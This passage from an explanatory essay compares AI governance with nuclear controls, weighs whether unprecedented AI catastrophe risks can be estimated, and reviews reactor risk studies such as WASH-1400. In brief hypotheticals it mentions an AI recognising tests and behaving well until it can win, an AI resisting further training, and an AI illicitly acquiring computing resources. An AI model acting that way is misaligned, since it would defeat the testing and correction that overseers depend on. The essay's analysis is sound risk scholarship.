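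This is more useful than arguing over whether AI "is like" the bomb, but it doesn't cover AI that is dangerous and expensive to build yet needs nothing physical that governments could monitor. That might happen if most of the cost were researchers' salaries. A model can also move from one case to another. Training it may take a vast data centre, which suits nuclear controls, but if somebody leaks the weights, the model suddenly becomes cheap to obtain.

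Dangerous but cheap AI is the most worrying case, because Vermeer offers no precedent that clearly worked in similar conditions. Asilomar succeeded among a fairly small group of researchers who agreed about the danger. AI researchers don't agree, and when some of them called for a pause in 2023, even many signatories of the letter ignored it.

A government also has to judge how dangerous AI is before it can use the rule to choose a response.

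### Computing chips as uranium

The best-developed comparison for the way AI is currently built likens the role of computer chips in AI to that of uranium in nuclear technology. Hatz finds several proposals based on it, including "Chips for Peace", under which member states would regulate their own leading developers, share AI's benefits widely and withhold essential inputs from states that didn't join.

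Sastry and colleagues compare enriching uranium with training an AI model. Miners extract uranium ore, mills turn it into a concentrate called yellowcake, and plants enrich it to a low or high level. Similarly, factories turn raw materials into chips, and developers use the chips to train a model that falls below or above some level of capability. Both processes are long, difficult and expensive. The match isn't exact, because uranium is the material being processed, while chips do the processing, as centrifuges do, so a data centre is more like an enrichment plant than a uranium stockpile.

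The comparison with nuclear technology is strongest on supply bottlenecks. Governments can count chips and deny them to particular buyers, and large data centres are hard to hide. The chip supply chain may be even easier to control than the nuclear one. Each of the sensitive goods that nuclear exporters agree to control has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, whereas some steps in making advanced chips depend on a single company.

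Some of the inspectors' methods don't carry over to AI chips. Inspectors use uranium's radioactivity to check what they have been told, but chips aren't radioactive. Enriched uranium also has a fairly narrow range of uses, while the same chips can train a dangerous model or a harmless one.

A more serious difference is that a leaked model, unlike a leaked bomb design, is ready to use, and running it takes far fewer chips than training it did. Sastry and colleagues consider the release of weights a significant threat to any system of control based on chips. Their comparison can therefore support using chip controls to limit who first trains a leading model, but not who has one afterwards, unless developers also keep the weights secure.

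### A threshold that keeps moving

Nuclear inspectors also benefit from a stable threshold. For decades, the IAEA has treated 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for a bomb. But the computing power needed to reach a given level of AI capability falls every year as algorithms improve.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated how fast better algorithms reduce the computing power needed for a given capability. They combined results from 38 benchmarks into a single capability score. To separate the effect of computing power from that of better algorithms, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained with one recipe at different sizes. Within these families, ten times as much computing power raised the score by about 0.39 on average. Among leading models, better algorithms added about 0.30 a year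 at constant computing power. Getting the same gain from computing power alone would take about six times as much of it, so the amount needed for a given capability falls about sixfold a year.

The estimate is very uncertain because it depends on only twelve Llama models. Using one family alone gives a fourfold annual fall, using another gives a twentyfold fall, and the full range runs from no fall to a fiftyfold one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses an earlier estimate of about threefold.

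*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates that the computing power needed to match an existing capability falls by a factor of 16 to 60 each year. Some of that fall may come from starting with models such as Grok 3, which is widely believed to have used far more computing power than necessary. Still, the catch-up rate is the rate that matters to a government trying to keep a capability from spreading.

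| Annual fall in computing power needed | Time for the requirement to fall tenfold |
|---|---|
| 3 times (earlier estimate) | 25 months |
| 6 times (Ho and colleagues) | 15 months |
| 16 times (catching up, low) | 10 months |
| 60 times (catching up, high) | 7 months |

Chips also improve, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* puts the gain in computing power per dollar at about 1.3 times a year. Combined with a sixfold gain from algorithms, that cuts the cost of a given capability by a factor of 7.8 each year, so a training run that costs $100 million today would cost about $210,000 in three years. With the earlier threefold gain from algorithms, it would cost about $1.7 million. Many organisations could afford either sum, whereas no comparable fall in cost has made enriched uranium affordable to them.

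In December 2026 Anthropic gave direct evidence that computing power is an unreliable guide to capability. Kaplan (2026) disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. California's law on frontier AI uses 10²⁶ as its threshold, so a regulator relying on that figure alone could miss some of the most capable models. Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). At the central rate that Ho and colleagues estimate, this tenfold reduction would offset only about 15 months of progress.

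Regulators could also miss gains in capability if they measure only one part of training. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* reports that three successive Claude Sonnet models performed almost identically after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's capability index. The gains came from reinforcement learning, a later stage that rewards successful work. Kaplan warns that limiting only pretraining could push developers towards more reinforcement learning. Nuclear inspectors similarly monitor plutonium as well as uranium, because either can be used to make a bomb.

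In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), the commenter backslashN called Anthropic's disclosure "really bad news" for treaties that rely on monitoring computing power. A reply pointed out that the disclosure covers most Claude models, not all, so the most powerful ones may have used more computing power. Better algorithms also help the developers with the most chips, who can use them to build even more capable systems. If some algorithms work well only at large scale, as Davidson describes, a developer with few chips gains less from learning about them. Kaplan still considers computing power perhaps the most important resource in AI research.

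Chip controls can therefore delay a rival and help keep the most advanced systems in a few hands for a time, but they can't keep a particular capability scarce for decades the way uranium controls have helped keep the bomb scarce. Sastry and colleagues suggested in 2024 that such controls may determine when a capability spreads rather than whether it does, and that society would have to use the delay to prepare. Automated research could shorten that delay. In the June essay, quoted by 龙 in *罕见！“AI巨头”呼吁全球暂停AI开发，警告模型正逐步具备“自我升级”能力*, Anthropic warns that training runs are easier to hide than missile silos. They will become even easier to hide if they need fewer chips.

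### What would favour each comparison

Martin and Halina preferred to compare AI with the electrical grid, which grew piecemeal under private ownership and needed regulation before it could work on a large scale. This comparison fits a future in which firms gradually connect many AI systems and no single system is decisive. The routes below can also combine, for example if models trained on vast numbers of chips took over AI research.

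| Route | Closest precedent | What would favour it |
|---|---|---|
| Scaled learning | Uranium enrichment | The best models need ever more computing power, and developers short of chips fall further behind |
| Better algorithms on modest hardware | Genetic engineering, with encryption as a warning | Small developers match leading models within months without obtaining their weights |
| AI automating its own research | Nuclear chain reaction | Progress keeps speeding up while computing power and human staff stay level |
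| Many systems joined up gradually | Electrical grid | Most of the economic effect comes from many specialised products, and losing any one model matters little |
| Brain emulation | Human Genome Project | A simulated fly or mouse brain behaves like the animal's |
| Hand-written reasoning | Conventional software | Systems of written rules outperform trained models on open-ended work |

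## Can a risk without precedent be estimated at all?

Even if everyone agreed on when transformative AI would arrive and how companies would build it, nobody would have any experience of living with it. Insurers can price a driver's risk because millions of people have driven before and some of them have crashed. Transformative AI is a first-of-a-kind technology, which means that it has no operating record from which anyone could count failures. Many people infer that any probability of an AI catastrophe is a guess. In steps, the argument is:

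1. People should trust a probability only if it comes from counting similar cases, from a theory that has passed tests, or from a forecaster with a good record on similar questions.
2. For a first-of-a-kind technology there are no similar cases, no tested theory of how it could cause a catastrophe, and no forecasters with a record on similar questions.
3. Therefore people should not trust any probability that such a technology will cause a catastrophe.

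The reasoning is valid, so a critic has to dispute a premise. Most of the dispute is about how much similarity is enough. Even people who accept the conclusion disagree about what to do next.

An early version of the argument concerned nuclear power. In *Science and Trans-Science* (1972), the physicist Alvin Weinberg used "trans-scientific" for questions of fact that can be stated in scientific terms but that science can't answer. One was whether very small doses of radiation cause mutations. Experiments on mice at high doses suggested that 150 millirems, slightly below the yearly dose that regulators then accepted for the public, would raise the mutation rate by half a per cent. Confirming this directly with 95 per cent confidence would take about eight billion mice.

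Another was the chance of a catastrophic reactor accident. Engineers estimated it by listing chains of component failures that could lead to one, then combining the components' failure rates, which they often knew from tests. This produced figures of around one in ten million per reactor per year. Weinberg distrusted them because nobody could prove that the engineers had thought of every way a reactor could fail, and nobody could check the answer. Even if the estimate were exactly right, running 1,000 reactors for 10,000 years, or ten million reactor-years, would still leave a 37 per cent chance of no accident.

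The reactor engineers were still better placed than anyone estimating the risk from AI. They had tested transistors and control-rod bearings in large numbers, whereas a neural network has no parts with known failure rates. They could also expect to learn more about accident rates as time passed, which is possible only if people survive the accidents. In a later essay, *Science and Its Limits*, Weinberg wrote that time "annihilates uncertainty" about these rates, because reactors keep running and people keep count of the accidents.

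### Three ways to defend a number

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, apply a fuller version of the argument to the risk that AI will cause human extinction. They object to using forecasts of this risk to justify policy, though not to making them as an academic exercise. Their reason is that a government that restricts people's freedom owes them an explanation, and a number alone is not an explanation. A forecaster could defend the number to a sceptic by induction from past cases, deduction from a theory, or appeal to a record of good judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor argue that all three fail for AI.

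Estimating a risk by induction requires a reference class, which is a set of similar past cases. Car insurers can choose among many reasonable classes of past drivers, and the choice might change their estimate by 20 per cent. For extinction caused by AI, forecasters have tried using animal extinctions, past transformations such as the Industrial Revolution, and accidents that killed many people. Narayanan and Kapoor think none of these provides evidence about the main uncertainties, which are whether anyone will develop superintelligent AI and whether anyone will lose control of it.

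They concede, however, that uniqueness is a matter of degree. They quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock on the possibility in 2015 that Greece would leave the euro. No country had left before, but a Greek exit would also have been a failed negotiation, a withdrawal from an international agreement and a forced change of currency, all of which had happened before. An AI catastrophe is much further from precedent than that, but some parts of it are familiar. Companies have often released products with faults they knew about, and operators have often switched off alarms that annoyed them. Records of such behaviour are some evidence about how carefully people would handle superintelligence, though they can't show whether it is possible.

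An estimate built up from separate stages can be wrong if it ignores how the stages depend on one another. In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2 per cent chance of winning the Republican nomination, by assuming a 50 per cent chance of surviving each of six stages. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, suggests that Silver probably overlooked this dependence, since a candidate strong enough to survive several stages is likely to survive the next. An 80 per cent chance at each stage would have given 26 per cent. The steps towards an AI catastrophe may also depend on one another, because a company that ignores one warning is more likely to ignore another.

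A long record of small events may not help estimate the risk of the largest ones either. titotal takes a data set of over 13,000 terrorist attacks, in which attacks become steadily rarer as the death toll rises, and extends the trend line to a death toll equal to the whole human population. This gives a 3 in a billion chance that a terrorist attack will cause extinction in the next fifty years, an estimate titotal advises against taking seriously. The trend holds across death tolls that differ by a factor of about a thousand, and extending it assumes that it continues over a further factor of ten million. If the line bent slightly downwards, the estimate could be a thousand times smaller.

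Researchers can estimate the risk from asteroids by deduction. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can work out from them how often larger ones should occur. Physicists can use data from nuclear tests to calculate how large an impact must be to raise enough dust to ruin harvests worldwide. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI. Some researchers have tried to predict what human-level AI will require by assuming it needs about as much computation as a brain. Narayanan and Kapoor consider that assumption far shakier than the ones about asteroids, and it wouldn't help estimate the chance of losing control of AI.

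### Scoring forecasts of rare events

The remaining option is to rely on a forecaster's judgement. People reasonably trust a weather forecaster who has often been right, without asking how the forecast works. Narayanan and Kapoor reply with a thought experiment about two forecasters, F and G, who each predict a long series of events whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1. F always gives the true probability. G does the same, except that G gives 1 per cent to any event less likely than that, even one whose true chance is one in a million. Narayanan and Kapoor ask how many forecasts it would take to show that F is better.

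A common way to grade forecasts is the logarithmic score, which is the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what actually happened. G loses to F only on events with a true probability below 1 per cent. These are only 1 per cent of the total, and G loses little on each. If G's lower limit is ε, the average gap per forecast is proportional to ε², or roughly one part in 10,000 when ε is 0.01. Luck also affects the scores, and its effect on an average shrinks only with the square root of the number of forecasts. Detecting the gap therefore takes on the order of 1/ε⁴ forecasts, or a hundred million. With the Brier score, which uses the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, the gap is proportional to ε³ and the number rises to the order of 1/ε⁶, or a trillion.

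These numbers are so large partly because F and G answer different questions. If both answered the same questions, their scores would differ only on the 1 per cent of events where their forecasts differ. Most of the luck would cancel out, and about 100,000 questions would give F a 95 per cent chance of finishing ahead. If every question concerned an event with a true probability below 1 per cent, about 1,000 would be enough. That is still a lot, but an organisation could collect them. Better measures may also help. *An Imbalance-Robust Evaluation Framework for Extreme Risk Forecasts* (Nikolopoulos, 2025) finds that several standard measures of forecast quality break down as events become rarer, and proposes replacements designed to stay usable.

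Overestimates of rare risks are therefore hard to detect, but not as hard as the thought experiment suggests. Narayanan and Kapoor's better objection is that skill at forecasting one kind of event may not extend to another. Few people would believe a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announced that aliens would land within a year. A thousand well-judged forecasts of floods and bank failures might be equally weak evidence of someone's judgement about AI.

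Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that forecasts of AI risk are too high. The logarithmic score infinitely penalises anyone who assigns zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster has a reason to report the higher end of a range. More exactly, they explain in a note, the score rewards reporting the mean. Someone who thinks the true chance is equally likely to be one in a million or 10 per cent should report about 5 per cent. That is also the right figure for weighing expected losses, though it may look inflated.

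People go wrong when they treat ignorance as a reason to give a high probability. titotal imagines a friend, Ed, who knows almost nothing about supervolcanoes and is asked how likely Yellowstone is to have a giant eruption in the next fifty years. Ed thinks it would be arrogant to be 99 per cent sure that it won't, so he answers 5 per cent. The best scientific estimate is about 1 in 14,000, so Ed's answer is about 700 times too high.

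### No second attempt

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares start from the same lack of experience and reach a much more alarming conclusion. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that developers can practise only on systems too weak to take over the world. If developers failed with the first system strong enough to do so, nobody would survive to learn from the failure, so engineers couldn't rely on trial and error, the usual way of making a technology safe.

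Narayanan and Kapoor conclude from the lack of precedent that governments shouldn't base policy on estimates of the risk, while Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that nobody should build the technology. The lack of precedent doesn't justify a ban by itself, so Yudkowsky and Soares also need reasons to expect failure, and they take several from past technologies. Nuclear reactors show that a process can run away faster than its operators can respond, and space probes show how hard it is to repair a machine that nobody can reach. In computer security, attackers look for weaknesses that the designers never considered.

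Yudkowsky and Soares can consistently call superintelligence unprecedented and argue from precedents, because they use the precedents to argue about mechanisms rather than frequencies. But they can't dismiss other people's historical comparisons merely because superintelligence would be new.

*Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, an essay about this problem, describes how engineers lost Viking 1, an American probe on Mars. They had expected something to go wrong, so they had built the probe to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to stop the battery from draining too far, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The probe could no longer receive corrections, and they never regained contact. AI developers could make a similar mistake if they trained a system in a way that led it to resist further training.

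Viking 1 was NASA's first attempt to land on Mars. It landed successfully and operated for more than six years. Its engineers could test its engines, parachute and software on Earth beforehand, and a first attempt can succeed if such tests are close enough to the actual conditions.

The main disagreement is whether tests on weaker AI systems are close enough to serve as precedents. A comment on *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who accuses Yudkowsky of confusing the claim that developers have to succeed on the first critical try with the claim that they can't learn anything from experiments and failures before it. Christiano expects them to learn a lot from those earlier experiments and failures. He is right that the claims are different, but experiments on weaker systems help only if stronger systems fail in similar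 ways. A system capable of taking over might recognise a test and behave well until it no longer had to.

Trial and error could also fail without any single fatal mistake. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if AI greatly speeds up research, society will face new challenges far faster than its institutions can handle. People might then fall behind because each new problem would arrive before they had understood the last one.

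### A tournament of 169 forecasters

The most thorough attempt to quantify these risks is the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments suit this subject badly, because feedback is slow and good short-term proxies for the long-term questions are hard to find.

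The participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions up to about two years ahead. They wrote down their reasons, debated in teams and revised their forecasts. The organisers paid bonuses for persuasive arguments. Forecasts for dates as distant as 2100 could not be scored in time to award prizes, so on those questions the organisers rewarded participants for predicting one another's forecasts. The medians below come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), except for the figures on AI, which Narayanan and Kapoor quote from the full report. A catastrophe here means the death of at least a tenth of humanity within five years.

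| Outcome by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% (AI experts) |

Forecasts varied widely around the medians. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.25 per cent or less, and another quarter at 12 per cent or more. Few participants changed their minds during the debate. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, consider this puzzling if participants were weighing the evidence methodically. It is less puzzling if they were looking to confirm what they already believed, on questions where nobody would soon prove them wrong. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the near future, and they overestimated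 how worried everyone else was.

The experts may not have been typical of their fields. Commenters on the institute's announcement pointed out that 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Concern about AI is common among effective altruists. About half of the experts also dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters.

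The wording of a question can affect estimates more than the choice of respondents. titotal quotes a separate survey by the institute, in which 912 college graduates gave a median estimate of 2 per cent for the risk of extinction from AI. In a follow-up, the institute gave examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of being killed by lightning, and asked for the answer in the form "1 in X". The median fell to 1 in 30 million, 600,000 times lower. An employee of the institute thought the effect was probably smaller among the tournament's participants, who were more used to probabilities or already had settled views. But even a much smaller effect could exceed the eightfold gap between the AI experts and the superforecasters.

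By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* compares those answers with the forecasts. AI did better than either group expected.

| What AI achieved | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Its score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Its score on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
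| Its score on QuALITY, comprehension of long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-level result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

If these four results were independent, they would favour the experts' view of AI progress by about 65 to 1. But anyone who underestimated language models would probably have made all four mistakes, so the evidence is closer in strength to a single result, between 2 and 4 to 1. Across all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and both expected too much of green hydrogen and of machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air. The median of all the forecasts was much more accurate than a typical participant's, but neither the median nor individual forecasters beat a simple rule that current trends would continue.

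The institute had hoped to learn whose long-term forecasts to trust. It found almost no correlation between forecasters' accuracy on the resolved questions and their beliefs about existential risk, so we can't use the results to judge whether 3 per cent or 0.38 per cent is closer to the truth. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's doubts about track records, at least until the next batch of questions resolves in 2030.

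The superforecasters' mistakes about AI progress also have limited bearing on the danger from AI. In a survey after the tournament, the organisers asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters' median for extinction from AI by 2100 rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the experts' rose from 2 to 6 per cent. (Not everyone answered, so the starting figures differ from those above.) The experts' estimate was about nine times the superforecasters' before this assumption and six times afterwards. Most of their disagreement is therefore about the risk if AGI arrives by 2070, which none of the resolved questions tested.

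### When the evidence fits both theories

Karger and colleagues attribute the stalemate to how people search for evidence. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* makes the stronger claim that even perfect reasoners could still disagree widely. The essay calls a probability "canonical" if all reasonable scientific frameworks give roughly the same figure from the available evidence. The chance of a large asteroid impact is canonical, even though nobody has ever seen such an impact, because routine observations lead everyone towards the same answer.

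An invented example shows why AI might be different. Suppose that a pessimistic theory implies a 50 per cent chance of catastrophe and an optimistic theory implies 1 per cent. Alice finds the pessimistic theory more natural and gives it an 80 per cent chance of being right, so her overall risk estimate is 0.8 × 50 + 0.2 × 1, or 40.2 per cent. Bob gives it only 10 per cent, so his estimate is 5.9 per cent. Evidence would normally bring them closer together. Under Bayes' rule, they should multiply their odds between the two theories by the ratio of the probabilities each theory assigned to what happened. But if both theories predict that AI will improve without disaster until some decisive moment, that ratio is 1 for every year before then, and Alice and Bob keep their original estimates.

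Evidence can even make Alice and Bob disagree more. If a new AI model finds many unknown security holes, Alice may conclude that AI's abilities are growing faster than people's ability to control them, while Bob may think the scare will prompt governments to regulate in time.

The essay goes too far in claiming that a thousand years of safe AI would do nothing to settle such disagreements, because that is true only if the theories make the same predictions about those years. Suppose the pessimistic theory implied a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe in each year after AI reached some level, and the optimistic theory implied 0.1 per cent. Twenty years at that level without a catastrophe would multiply the odds in favour of the optimistic theory by about eight. The essay's argument works best for theories in which a dangerous AI behaves well until it can win, because those theories also predict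 a period of safety.

Frameworks also affect what people count as a catastrophe. Some writers define an existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but observation could never confirm that a loss was permanent, because people might recover later. The tournament avoided this problem by counting extinction as a population below 5,000. That made the question clear, but it left out futures in which many people survive without control over what happens to them.

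As a remedy, the essay proposes that rival camps agree in advance on a precursor, a lesser event that would come before the catastrophe. One example is an AI system illicitly acquiring $100 million of computing resources without human direction. The camps would also have to agree beforehand whether seeing the precursor should raise or lower their estimates.

### Deciding without an agreed number

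Even if nobody can give a trustworthy probability of catastrophe, governments still have to decide whether to restrict AI, and doing nothing is one of the options. Suppose, with invented figures, that a safety rule would cost $1 billion and halve the chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The rule would be worth its cost if the chance of catastrophe without it were above 0.2 per cent. An official who rejects the rule to save money is acting as though the chance were lower. The official doesn't need a precise probability, but has to judge whether it is above or below 0.2 per cent.

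Narayanan and Kapoor advise governments to choose policies that suit a range of risk estimates and would help even if the risk were negligible. This is good advice where such policies exist. But they also tell governments to reject limits on AI development, which they think would probably increase existential risk. A reader of their essay objected that people who can't estimate a risk can't be confident that a policy would raise it, and asked whether policies should also help if the risk is high.

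Narayanan and Kapoor treat the two sides differently because they put the burden of proof on anyone who wants to restrict freedom. That is a political principle, and it doesn't follow from ignorance about the risk. American nuclear regulators put the burden on the builder. Weinberg describes how a company that wanted a reactor had to convince a licensing board that it could run the plant with "reasonable assurance" of public health and safety, even though scientists couldn't determine the chance of a catastrophe.

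Another approach is to leave the probability open and find out how much the decision depends on it. According to *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, Nick Bostrom does this in a paper on when to build superintelligence. He works out the best timing for probabilities of catastrophe from 1 to 99 per cent.

Reactor engineers had to make such decisions before anyone could check their estimates. American engineers enclosed their reactors in containment shells and added one safety system after another. Soviet engineers left the shells off their pressurised water reactors for years, because they thought the accidents a shell is meant to contain were too unlikely to be credible, and that a shell wouldn't hold in a severe one. Weinberg considered the American caution an advantage and credited it partly to public debate. By 1972 the newer Soviet reactors of this type had containment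 shells too.

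## How well were earlier first-of-a-kind risks estimated?

Reactor engineers were eventually able to check their risk estimates against years of operation, which included a few meltdowns. Enough time has also passed to check what experts said about the first atomic bombs, the hydrogen bomb, gene splicing and the Space Shuttle. These outcomes are evidence of how far wrong capable people have gone, and in which direction, when assessing a technology with no record of its own, though they don't show how dangerous AI is.

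The fullest evidence concerns nuclear power. *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study* (Wellock, 2021) describes how the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which both promoted and regulated American reactors, spent two decades trying to estimate the probability of a disaster. In 1957 an AEC study concluded that a major accident could kill 3,400 people and do $7 billion of damage. The agency polled experts and put the probability at around one in a million per reactor per year, but admitted that nobody would ever know the exact figure. According to *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study* (Bartel, 2016), some experts refused to give a number because doing so would suggest that someone could calculate it.

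In the mid-1960s the AEC tried again to estimate the risk of a major reactor accident. Contractors working from the short operating record could conclude only that a reactor would have a major accident at most once in 500 years. A second estimate, which combined judgement with failure data, put the chance between one in 100 million and one in 10 quadrillion per year. The two estimates are compatible because the first is only an upper limit, but the highest figure is 20 trillion times the lowest. AEC staff judged the estimates useless, and the agency didn't publish them.

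Some early estimates of nuclear reactor risk were very low because they multiplied several small probabilities together. *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents* (Raju, 2014) describes a 1966 assessment in which General Electric gave each of three major subsystems a one in 100 chance of failing in a year, and concluded that a catastrophe would happen once in a million years. That is correct only if the three fail independently. A few years later, the company put the chance that a reactor would fail to shut down after a routine disturbance at less than one in 400 trillion, while experts in the United States, Canada and Britain put it between one in 100 and one in 10,000. A manufacturing defect had disabled the shutdown relays at a West German reactor, so the experts had reason to worry about faults that defeat several backups at once.

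### Building an estimate from parts

In 1972 the AEC recruited Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to estimate reactor risks more rigorously. About sixty people worked on the study for three years, at a cost of some $4 million. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which took over the AEC's regulatory work in January 1975, published it that October as the *Reactor Safety Study*, usually called WASH-1400. It was the first full probabilistic risk assessment of a nuclear power plant. It covered large water-cooled reactors of the kind then running in America, and the analysts examined two plants in detail.

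The analysts combined two kinds of diagram. An event tree starts with an initial failure, such as a burst cooling pipe, and branches at each safety system depending on whether that system works. Some branches end in a melted core. A fault tree works backward from the failure of one safety system to the combinations of broken pumps, stuck valves and human mistakes that could cause it. Together, the diagrams let the analysts estimate the risk of an unprecedented accident from records of pump and valve failures.

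An example with invented figures shows the method and its weak point. Suppose a pipe bursts once in 1,000 years, and the core then melts only if two emergency pumps both fail. If each pump fails one time in 10, independently, both fail one time in 100, and the chance of a melt is one in 100,000 per year. Now suppose that one time in 50 the same maintenance mistake has disabled both pumps. The chance that both fail rises to about 3 per cent, and the risk of a melt triples. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and an analyst can include it in the estimate only after thinking of the mistake that causes it.

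WASH-1400 put the chance of a core melt at about one in 20,000 per reactor per year. It gave the uncertainty in its probabilities as roughly a factor of five either way, which implies a range from one in 100,000 to one in 4,000. By then, American plants had run for about 200 reactor-years without a melt. That record could hardly test the estimate, because even a true rate of one in 200 would have left a 37 per cent chance of no melts.

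The figure surprised the AEC, which had paid for the study. In May 1973, before doing much work on the fault trees, Rasmussen had told the agency's commissioners to expect the traditional estimate of one in a million. The draft of August 1974 gave one in 17,000, nearly sixty times higher. Most of the risk came from small leaks, human error and common-cause failures rather than the large pipe break that designers had spent years guarding against. This counts in the method's favour, because the analysts worked for an agency that wanted reassurance, yet by using fault trees they reached a less reassuring answer than they had by intuition.

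The executive summary, by contrast, compared reactors with more familiar dangers, giving 100 reactors the same chance of killing 1,000 people as meteorites. Wellock traces these comparisons to James Ramey, an AEC commissioner who saw the study's value for public relations. The summary did little to distinguish risks based on counts of past events, such as air crashes, from the reactor risk, which Rasmussen's team had calculated with large uncertainties.

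### What the reviewers could and couldn't say

Congressional critics complained that the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and in 1977 the NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978), in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, praised the study's event and fault trees but distrusted its numbers. They could not tell whether the core-melt figure was too high or too low. Some problems suggested it was too low. The analysts had handled common-cause failures poorly, and the reviewers did not believe that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people added as little to the risk as WASH-1400 claimed. But the analysts had also adopted many of the regulators' cautious assumptions and given operators no credit for improvising, which could have made the figure too high. In 1975, for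 example, after a fire damaged more than 1,600 cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama, the staff used emergency repairs to shut the reactors down.

The reviewers were sure only that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They blamed thin data, bad statistics and a text so hard to follow that outside experts couldn't check it. One of them, Frank von Hippel, doubted that the method could ever give much confidence that meltdowns were far rarer than the operating record alone could show. The other reviewers didn't share his doubt, which was close to one Weinberg had raised six years earlier. They recommended using the trees more widely, mainly to find out which failures mattered most.

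In January 1979, two months before the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary of WASH-1400, its study of reactor accident risks, and warned against relying on the study's absolute figures. According to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short account by the NRC's historian, the decision made the agency's staff wary of probabilistic risk assessment.

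### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 the pumps that fed the secondary cooling system at Three Mile Island Unit 2, in Pennsylvania, stopped working. The backup pumps failed to take over because of an unauthorised maintenance procedure. A relief valve opened to let out the rising pressure, as it should have, but then stuck open, and coolant escaped through it. The control panel showed that the valve had closed. The operators misread their instruments and turned off pumps that the reactor needed. Part of the core melted, but little radiation left the site.

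WASH-1400 had not included this sequence. It had studied a plant with a different design, and Bartel notes that it had no branch in which operators misread a meter and switched off the pumps they needed. But it had identified small leaks and human error as leading causes of meltdowns at a time when most safety work concerned large leaks. It had also predicted that most meltdowns would do little harm outside the plant. Official inquiries into the accident recommended wider use of risk assessment, and the method's reputation recovered.

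The accident fitted the core-melt figure less well. American commercial reactors had run for about 400 reactor-years by then. At the study's rate of one melt in 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of at least one melt in that time was 2 per cent, and at one in 2,000 it was 18 per cent. Three Mile Island therefore favoured the higher rate by about nine to one, which is substantial evidence from a single event but not enough to refute the study. *Evaluation of the Three Mile Island accident in the context of WASH-1400*, from the Los Alamos laboratory, found the accident consistent with the study's probabilities. However, it compared the accident with the estimate for a small release of radioactivity, so it supports the core-melt figure only indirectly.

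### Half a century of operating experience

By the end of 2012, the world's commercial reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years. Raju counts eight reactors that suffered significant melting: two at Saint-Laurent in France, one each at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl and Greifswald in East Germany, and three at Fukushima in Japan. That is a rate of about one per 1,900 reactor-years, roughly ten times WASH-1400's central estimate.

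| Estimate or record | Core melts per reactor-year |
|---|---|
| WASH-1400, central figure | 1 in 20,000 |
| WASH-1400, top of its stated range | 1 in 4,000 |
| World record to 2012, counting eight reactors | 1 in 1,900 |
| World record to 2012, counting Fukushima once | 1 in 2,500 |
| Manufacturers' or operators' figures for three newer designs | 1 in 1.4 million to 1 in 10 million |

The world record is not quite a fair test of WASH-1400, which concerned American water-cooled reactors. Chernobyl and the two French reactors used graphite and had very different designs. About a hundred American reactors have operated for most of the time since the study, and none has melted down since Three Mile Island. One meltdown in more than 4,000 reactor-years is near the top of the study's range. A single accident is too few to establish a rate, and American plants became safer after 1979, partly because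 their operators learned from the study and the accident. The study's central estimate was probably too low, perhaps by a factor of five or ten, and its stated uncertainty was too narrow, as Lewis and colleagues had said.

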